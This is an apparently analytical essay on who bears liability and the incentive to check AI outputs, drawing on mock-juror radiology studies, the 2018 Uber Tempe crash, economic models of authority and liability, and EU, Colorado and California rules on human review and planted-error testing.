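Mock jurors were much harsher on a radiologist who had overruled an AI's flag. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they blamed the radiologist only slightly less than when no AI was used, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that these differences were not statistically significant. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything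 perfect", and that disclosing its error rate corrects this. Disclosure clearly helped the radiologist in the brain case. In the cancer case, the drops in blame were only six or seven percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 130 people in each group.

These jurors punished a radiologist more for overruling an AI's correct flag (a false alarm about the AI's output) than for accepting its wrong all-clear (a missed error), even though the patient suffered the same harm either way. This difference in punishment favours agreeing with the AI.

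### Following the AI's advice on treatment

Something similar happens with treatment decisions. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia and colleagues, 2021) and extended it to Germany. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint themselves, so the study recruited 248 German doctors along with 1,202 American and 1,358 German members of the public.

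In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US public | German public | German doctors |
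|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated a doctor's decision about 0.4 points higher when it followed the AI's advice than when the same dose went against it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. German doctors were especially forgiving of a colleague who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice, and rated that decision 0.76 points higher than giving the same dose against its advice. The German public rated doctors higher for following the AI only when the dose was standard.

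The results for unusual advice matter most for sign-off, because that is where a careful reviewer might suspect a mistake. All three groups rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose the AI recommended about the same as one who gave the standard dose instead. Refusing the advice therefore gave no clear protection. It may still help or hurt a little, because the statistical test rules out only a medium or large difference.

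The patient was harmed in every case used in these experiments. When a doctor rejects bad advice and keeps the patient safe, the case never reaches a jury. The legal system therefore punishes some doctors who wrongly overrule an AI but has no way to reward those who are right to do so.

### Reading the scan twice

A visible extra step seems to protect radiologists who overrule the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (Bernstein and colleagues, Nature Health, March 2026) used the brain case again with 282 participants. In the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that made the bleeding catastrophic.

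Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these, 106 out of 142 (74.7%) found a breach of duty. The other half read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it, and had missed the bleed both times. Of these, 74 out of 140 (52.9%) found a breach.

The second figure is close to the 56.3% who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment. The samples differ, but an independent first look seems to have removed most of the extra blame for overruling the AI. Jurors may have thought that two looks showed more care than one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests instead that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, which is an odd explanation because the radiologist in this case had overruled it.

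A first look without the AI could also improve diagnosis. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. The experiment did not test this, because it measured blame and its story fixed the accuracy of the two readings. It also did not include a case in which the AI missed the bleed too, so it is unclear whether a double reading would protect a radiologist in that case, as AJMC's report on the study notes.

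These participants answered alone and with far less detail than a real jury hears. Deliberation could shrink or widen the difference between the groups. If twelve such people took a first vote, there would be about a 94% chance of a majority against the radiologist who read once and about a 47% chance of a majority against the one who read twice. If the first majority usually prevails, a moderate difference in opinion could become a very large difference in verdicts.

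### What a self-protective doctor would do

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, thinks radiologists have an obvious incentive to agree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird said in Penn State's account. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, which also raise healthcare costs for everyone.

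The size of the incentive also depends on how often missed bleeds lead to trials and on what losing a trial and following up a scan cost the radiologist. Suppose that one missed bleed in ten leads to a trial, that losing costs the radiologist the equivalent of $100,000, and that following up a scan costs them $50 in time. Given the jurors' verdicts above, missing a bleed costs the radiologist about $5,600 on average without AI and $7,300 after overruling a flag. A radiologist who cared only about these costs would follow up any scan with more than a 0.9% chance of a bleed without AI, or 0.7% if the AI had flagged it. The expected cost of a miss already makes the threshold very low without AI, and the extra penalty for overruling a flag lowers it only a little further.

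The AI's record could matter more. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer can then see which flags the radiologist overruled. If that access doubled the chance of a trial, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. The AI can therefore raise both the chance that an error is traced and the penalty, though only for errors that it caught and the radiologist didn't.

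The double reading instead tempts radiologists to rush the first reading. Under the same assumptions, it saves the radiologist about $2,200 for each flagged bleed they miss. If that happens once in 1,000 scans, the saving is roughly $2 per scan, which would not pay for a minute of most radiologists' time. A ten-second glance before opening the AI's result would cost less than that, and the log might look the same to a jury. A hospital that adopts double reading to reduce its legal risk therefore has to make sure the first reading is a real one, perhaps by requiring a written finding before the AI's answer appears.

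The experiments measured the opinions of people judging doctors, so they don't show whether doctors actually behave this way, and Baird's remark is an inference from them. There is evidence that doctors worry about blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome. The clinicians who reported editing AI-drafted notes more carefully under legal scrutiny seem to share this worry. But worry about lawsuits could make a radiologist follow more flags, look harder at every scan or avoid using the AI at all. A better test would compare how often radiologists overrule flags before and after their hospital starts storing them, and check how many of the overruled flags were right.

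### The moral crumple zone

The mock jurors judged a radiologist who had the scan, the training and the time to read it, but many people who oversee machines have much less control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the public and the press often blame the nearest human, even if that person could barely influence it. The term compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

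One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off the emergency cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the indicator they relied on was misleading. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish writes that the way aircraft autopilots are certified also leads to blaming the human. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot.

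The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer rather than the technicians who ran it. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had months to trace it before the story became public. A moral crumple zone is more likely to form when a dramatic accident makes the news at once and someone was visibly at the controls.

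Elish's theory concerns perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside. If people blame the nearest human regardless of what that person did, a careful reviewer and a careless one face similar consequences after an accident, so the threat of blame gives neither much reason to check.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. Most final reviewers approve each action in advance, but this car carried on unless she stopped it.

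The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software made several mistakes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then hold back hard braking for a second, in case of a false alarm, and to leave the emergency to the driver. Uber had also designed the system to turn off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

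Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

That makes her an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone. She had no say over the software, the disabled automatic braking or Uber's decision, about five months earlier, to put one person in each car instead of two, but she did control whether she looked at the road, and looking would probably have been enough. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes.

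The idea fits the legal consequences better than the crash itself. Soon after Herzberg's death, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault but the driver might be charged. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Billeaud and Snow (2023) reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

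Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and took more than ninety test cars off Arizona's roads, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. It closed its testing operation in Tempe, laying off Vasquez, and did not resume tests of the system until December 2018. Uber, which had made several of the decisions behind the crash, lost money and time, while Vasquez, whom it had paid to watch the road, got a criminal record.

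### Why the threat of prison did not keep her eyes on the road

Vasquez had more to lose than almost any reviewer at a desk. A serious crash could have injured her or sent her to prison, and Uber's rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Yet she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked away for 26.5 seconds straight.

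She was in less physical danger than it seems. She was wearing a seat belt in a large SUV, and the person in its path was a pedestrian. A collision with a lorry could have killed her, but failing to see someone on foot mostly endangered other people.

The criminal penalty was severe but unlikely. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash. If one run in 50,000 ends in a death, and the driver would regard a conviction as a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is only $20 per run. One crash is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and hardly anyone makes such a calculation. But Vasquez had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and that experience would have taught her that little happens when the computer drives. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare.

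Dismissal was a more immediate threat, but Uber seldom enforced its phone policy. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking the policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

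Incentives may still affect attention. No penalty can fully stop minds from wandering during dull work, but starting a television show is a choice. A prison sentence at odds of thousands to one did not prevent that choice, but a modest penalty that was almost certain to follow within minutes might have. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. It also put a second person back in each car, who can watch the road and see what the driver is doing.

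### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to that account, the causes included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) identifies the AI as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and select targets, and says the cuts affected staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

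Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly right, because software that correctly processes an outdated record of a building will still produce a wrong target. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that such systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have chosen some of them long before the war.

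If the reported causes are right, a heavier penalty for the officer who approved the strike might not have prevented much. An officer who sees an old image, and has lost the colleagues who would have looked for a newer one, may have no sign that anything is wrong. Fear of punishment could still have led a commander to insist on a recent image, but that would have caused a delay, which the pace of the campaign discouraged.

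The consequences for individuals are unclear. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the results had not appeared by July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. That month members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In Tempe, video of the driver's face was on television within days, but the public has no such picture of whoever approved the target in Minab, and the headlines blamed the AI. An institution that keeps its reviewers anonymous can let blame fall on the AI, even after a disaster so public that Elish's theory would lead one to expect a human scapegoat.

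## Who should have the duty to check: theory, law and working designs

After an accident, people often blame whoever is most visible. Legislatures and employers can instead decide in advance who has to check the work. Economists were studying that choice decades before people used AI to draft legal briefs.

### Authority, motive and the cheapest way to avoid an error

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why a person with the right to decide may have little control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects is best. A superior who finds out picks their own favourite, but an uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes if their interests are similar enough, because choosing blindly could be disastrous. In that case, the superior has only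 formal authority, and the subordinate has real authority.

The superior puts in effort until

(1 − a × e) × B = cost of a little more effort

Here B is the value of the superior's favourite project, e is the chance that the subordinate has found a project to propose, and a is the chance that the proposal is also the superior's favourite. If an AI system always has a proposal and it is the right one 98% of the time, the superior's expected gain from looking is only 2% of B. In the model, a superior who interferes a lot discourages the subordinate from searching, which is a reason to hold back. That reason mostly disappears with an AI system, because its output doesn't get worse when somebody is likely to overrule it.

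Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, asked who monitors the monitor. They proposed letting the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else, so that the monitor loses money by slacking. A reviewer could similarly be paid a share of the value of the harm they prevent. In the running example, a $10 check prevents $600 of harm on average when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, so a 2% share would be worth $12 and the reviewer would check. At an error rate of 0.2%, the share would have to be about 17% to cover the $10. Somebody would also have to estimate the harm each caught error would have done.

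In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. He and Jon Hirschoff later redefined this as the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. That party needs knowledge and power, but not a prior motive, because liability supplies one. At Cigna, it was probably whoever maintained the list of accepted tests, rather than the doctor who signed. One correction to the list could prevent thousands of wrong denials, while a doctor would have had to open thousands of files.

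Suing only employers may not make employees careful enough, as A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1993) explained in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* A firm that has to pay for harm wants careful staff, but its harshest penalty is usually dismissal. An employee who would lose $50,000 by being dismissed has too little reason to prevent an error that costs the firm $5 million. The state can threaten harsher penalties, including prison.

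### When the operator should pay, and when the developer should

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for the operator, who uses an AI system, with liability for the developer, who builds it. In the model, an expert such as a doctor or lawyer chooses between a safe course, which gains nothing, and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky course does harm H to someone else, and the expert also suffers a loss d in reputation or conscience.

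The AI system advises for or against the risky course. Its information is sound and its advice is right with probability p. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its advice is no better than a coin toss. A check costs the expert k and exposes a hallucination with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise p above a publicly known baseline, but customers can't see whether it has.

The analysis mostly concerns courses that are too dangerous to take without good advice. If the operator is liable, an expert who would otherwise follow the AI's go-ahead checks it first when

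chance that the go-ahead is a hallucination × m × [q(H + d) − V] > k

The expression in brackets is what the expert saves, on average, by playing safe after discovering a hallucination. If the developer is liable instead, the expert no longer pays H and the expression shrinks to qd − V, which is negative when the expert's reputation matters little. In that case, the expert would go ahead even knowing that the advice was worthless, and so never checks it.

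De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with V = 4, H = 20, d = 4, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2. The table shows their example at four baselines. Joint value is the combined gain of the expert and developer after paying for harm, checks and improvements to the AI.

| Baseline reliability (p) | Operator liable: what the expert does with a go-ahead | Joint value | Developer liable: reliability after investment, with no checks | Joint value |
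|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Checks it | 0.50 | 48% | 0.23 |
| 50% | Checks it | 1.12 | 63% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Checks it | 2.04 | 89% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Follows it unchecked | 2.36 | 98% | 2.60 |

In this example, operator liability is better when the baseline is between about 14% and 65%. Above 65%, developer liability is better. A liable expert would keep checking until the baseline reached about 89%, but between 65% and 89% the improvement in the AI is worth more than the checks it replaces. These percentages depend entirely on the chosen numbers, but De Chiara and colleagues prove the general pattern. For dangerous activities, operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads someone to check, and once the technology is good enough, developer liability is always better.

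Developer liability is useful because customers can't observe improvements in an AI's accuracy and so won't pay more for them. Without liability for harm, the developer has no reason to make those improvements. If accuracy were public, operator liability would produce both the right amount of checking and the right investment in the AI. Independent testing could therefore partly replace developer liability, and would strengthen the case for leaving liability with the operator.

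Other results are less intuitive. An expert who cares a lot about reputation may refuse to use an AI whose developer is liable, because they foresee that they won't check its output and that a disaster will still hurt their reputation. Better checking can also lead to a worse AI, because a developer that expects the expert to catch most hallucinations expects to pay for fewer accidents and may invest too little in improving the AI. For low-risk activities, the expert behaves the same under either liability rule, so developer liability is always better.

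De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise in which the operator is liable unless they checked. This encourages checking, but sometimes only for show, because an expert who would go ahead whatever the check found is better protected by a check that reveals less. Suppose that there is a 2% chance of $50,000 in harm, and that a check shifts liability to the developer unless it exposes a hallucination. A check that exposes 60% of hallucinations saves the expert $400 on average, while one that exposes 10% saves $900.

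The model's main weakness when applied to sign-off is that its expert both does the checking and pays for the harm. At an insurer or hospital, the operator is a company and the reviewer is an employee. Operator liability leads to checking only if the company passes the incentive on to the reviewer, and Polinsky and Shavell's argument about dismissal implies a limit on how far it can do so.

### Making the signer answer personally

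The signer is often the last person who can stop an error before it does harm, and the signature makes the error easy to trace. A personal penalty also applies to people whom an employer cannot or will not discipline. British audits seem to have improved after partners had to sign in their own names, even though no new fine was introduced.

Signers often control neither their review quota nor the evidence they are given. Penalizing them for missed errors may then only create a "moral crumple zone", in which they take the blame for failures they had little control over, or lead them to block everything. The penalty also has to be very large to motivate checking when the AI is rarely wrong, and few employees could pay it.

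Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, keeps the personal stake but places it on senior managers. Each senior manager at a financial firm has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it. A manager can hire more reviewers, lower a quota or switch off a faulty system, which the employee who signs usually can't.

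In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. The bank itself had been ordered to pay almost £49 million. The case shows that a regulator can hold one executive responsible for a technical failure, but the fine came five years after the failure. Since the authorities have fined few senior managers, an executive who thinks only about money might still ignore the risk of a fine.

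Some central bankers seem to prefer this kind of responsibility to human approval of each output. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators worldwide, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. An accountable manager can still require a human signature on certain outputs, but must then answer for whether the signer actually checked them.

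Open-source software projects have moved the duty to the person who submits the code. A maintainer decides whether to accept a contribution and may have hundreds waiting. The Linux kernel's guidance on AI coding assistants bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. LLVM, which makes tools for building software, expects contributors to read AI-generated code before asking anyone else to review it.

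Calabresi would probably approve of rules that make submitters check AI-written code, because submitters know what they asked the agent to do, can run the program before sending it, and could otherwise leave a volunteer with an hour of checking and lose almost nothing by it. Regular contributors risk a reputation that took years to build, but someone with a new account and no plans to return risks very little, so maintainers still need to read the code or limit what newcomers can submit. It is unclear whether these rules have reduced the number of defects.

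### Making the employer answer

An employer decides how many items a reviewer sees, what evidence comes with them and whether a delay counts against the reviewer. It can also compare thousands of decisions and notice patterns that no individual reviewer could. In the running example, an employer liable for the full $50,000 of harm would pay $10 for a check that prevents $600 of it.

That calculation assumes that every victim makes a successful claim. If only one in 20 does, the check saves the employer $30, which is still more than the $10 it costs. If the AI's error rate also falls to 0.2%, the saving drops to $3 and the employer stops checking. Courts could correct for this by awarding 20 times the harm, but they rarely do anything similar.

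The European Union's AI Act gives duties to both the developer and the operator of a high-risk system. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop it from running. Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of facial recognition and similar technology, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

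Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no penalty for an individual overseer who approves everything without reading it. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. She objects that although the Act requires someone who can override the system, AI models can respond badly to correction, leaving users no choice but to start over. Employers can also penalise reviewers who object. The "support" that Article 26 requires might include protection from such penalties, but the article doesn't mention quotas or discipline.

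Colorado has gone further in defining a real check. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers automated decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and other important matters, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence, understands the main factors behind the output and "does not default to the system output". Cigna's batches would have met almost none of these requirements.

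Operators must review an adverse decision this way only if the person who receives it asks, and then only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law therefore lets the person with the strongest motive to find an error decide whether to request a review. But few people may do so. Cigna, for example, expected 5% of patients to appeal.

Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, explains how they would apply to hiring. If an employer looks at an AI score before or during a decision, the rules presume that the score influenced it. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything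 else. If a rejected applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 45 days to complete it, and AI "may not assist".

These rules count fast review as evidence against the employer, whereas most employers treat speed as a good sign. As Staney says of recruiters, "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." The rules also count evidence that the employer decided against the AI's output in its favour, so a cautious firm might reject a few good recommendations to build a record. A planted-error test would be better evidence, because it would show whether reviewers disagree with the AI when they should.

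California's new rules, which start on the same day, also reward employers for real review. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. In both states, an employer can avoid some regulation by having someone check properly, but the employee who checks receives none of the benefit.

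Colorado employers face little immediate risk. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary, says that only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, that until 2030 companies get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, and that individuals get no new right to sue. Enforcement is also on hold while a court considers a challenge by the AI company xAI, and Staney reports that the pause will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The state has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least a year to comply.

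Business groups also object to how much review the law could require. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, warned that giving people the same rights over routine decisions as over dismissals would spread reviewers too thin. The concern is reasonable because volume is one of the main reasons reviewers stop reading. But it supports choosing carefully which decisions need review, and the statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions that don't affect access to an opportunity.

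### Making the developer answer

A developer can fix an error for all customers at once, while reviewers have to catch it each time it appears. If a system produces a million outputs a month, lowering its error rate from 2% to 1.9% prevents 1,000 errors a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have to check more than 80,000 outputs to stop as many. Developer liability also works when the operator is too small to pay for the harm.

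By 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that will make this liability easier to enforce. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim because someone else, such as a reviewer, should have caught the problem, though it may try to recover part of the money from them.

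The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. Under it, a patient who receives a wrong dose may have a claim against the developer, but an applicant who loses a job offer or a litigant who loses a case does not. The EU withdrew a second proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue AI operators for a broad range of damage, so it has strengthened liability for developers more than for operators. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, this is preferable for reliable systems and low-risk activities, but not for dangerous activities where people still need to check.

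The main argument against relying on developers is that they don't know the case. No improvement to a general-purpose model can reveal that a nurse recorded the wrong body part. An operator who can pass all the liability to the developer may also use the system carelessly or for jobs it can't do. Colorado tries to prevent this in discrimination cases by dividing responsibility according to fault. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉安庭, 2026), a developer shares responsibility only if the operator used the system as intended. The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

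Some developers have accepted liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to reducing infringement, because it will pay for any failure. Other developers warn users to verify everything, which returns the duty to check to users, who are the least likely to be able to judge how often the AI is wrong.

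Developers can also help the reviewer. Colorado requires them to give operators instructions for human review and a list of the system's known limitations. An August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added that these should include, where appropriate, a way to find out which factors led to a particular output. That would make each check easier for whoever has the duty to make it.

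### Paying people to find errors

Opposing lawyers find fake citations because they gain from doing so. An employer can create a similar motive by paying an independent checker for each error they find. A checker who doesn't report to the signer's manager also has no backlog to clear, and so no reason to approve a doubtful output.

Checkers who are paid for each error they find may have a reason to report errors that don't exist. An employer might pay $833 for each real error, the bounty that justified a $10 check when the AI was wrong 2% of the time. Someone who flags every output without reading it would then earn an average of almost $17 per output. The employer can remove this profit by charging the checker at least $17 for each false alarm.

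The software project curl had no such charge. It paid people who reported security flaws, which for several years helped to find real ones. In January 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end, partly because the project was receiving so many poor reports written with AI. In 2025, fewer than one report in 20 had described a real flaw, and volunteers had to investigate the rest. The reward had encouraged people to look for errors, but also to submit guesses that others had to check.

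Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows the answers in advance. Airports have used them for decades. X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the picture learns at once that it was fake, and the system records a miss if the screener doesn't flag it.

Planted threats address a well-established tendency to miss targets that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced later misses, mostly by making people more willing to report a target rather than better at seeing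 one. Planted threats may therefore also raise false alarms, and an airport has to decide how many extra bag searches it can accept.

A good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that screeners will stop a real weapon. In 2015 American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 tests, although screeners had been seeing planted images for years. The tests included searches of people as well as bags, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone, but they suggest that an organisation should test the whole process, not just the part where planting errors is easy.

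Companies that hire data labellers call planted items "gold questions". A labeller who gets too many wrong loses pay or access to the work. In *Ensuring Quality in Crowdsourced Search Relevance Evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) varied how often each possible answer was the right one in these questions. Labellers did best when every answer was equally common. If most gold questions have the same answer, labellers can learn to give that answer instead of judging each item.

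Labellers can also learn to recognise gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed how a group could do this by sharing the items they had seen, since companies tend to reuse a small set. Labellers who use AI may also pass any gold question that the AI can answer. McClune cites a report that contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. Questions based on the AI's own past mistakes, as Yin and colleagues propose, would be harder to pass this way.

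### Replacing item-by-item approval

An automatic checker doesn't need a motive and doesn't tire. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while human testers approved the same commands 86% of the time. That makes a strong case for taking routine approvals away from people, who could then spend their time on the few decisions the checker can't settle.

An automated checker may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. If both were trained on similar data, the checker may fail to flag a plausible but false statement from the system. A human reviewer might miss it too, but removing the reviewer also removes someone who could notice a new kind of problem. The cases still left to people will be unusually difficult, and reviewers who no longer see routine work may lose the skill to judge them.

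An organisation can also give up item-by-item approval gradually. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne creams from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

This arrangement requires the most attention when errors are probably most common and the reviewer's interest is fresh. The short list also limits the harm from any error the reviewer misses.

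Even perfect results at each stage would be only moderately reassuring. If a physician finds no errors among 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level). After 500 prescriptions with no errors found, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only 60%, they rise to 5% and 1%. Planting a few errors in the first stage would help show whether the system is safe or the reviewer is inattentive, provided that the planted errors never reached the pharmacy.

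With a weekly sample, a patient may have used a wrong prescription for days before the physician finds it. That delay may be tolerable for an acne cream. For a drug that can kill at the wrong dose, someone or something would still have to check each prescription before it took effect, because a sample would measure the error rate without protecting the patient.

### When the person with the motive cannot see or stop the error

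Moving the duty to check to whoever has the incentive could leave it with someone who can't carry it out. Nick van Terheyden had an incentive to challenge Cigna's error and a physician's training, which most patients lack, but he still needed seven months to overturn the denial.

| Who might check | Do they gain by finding an error? | Can they see it? | Can they stop the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
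| Employee who signs | Only if someone rewards or penalises them | If they have the file, time and training | Yes |
| Employer | Yes, if liable | Through staff, audits and planted errors | Yes |
| Developer | Yes, if liable | Knows the system but not the case | Only through the system's design |
| Person affected | Yes | Knows their own facts, rarely the AI's reasons | Usually only by appealing |
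| Rival or paid checker | Yes | With access to the evidence | Only if someone gives them that power |
| Automatic checker | Needs no motive | Errors that it was built to find | Yes, if nothing can bypass it |

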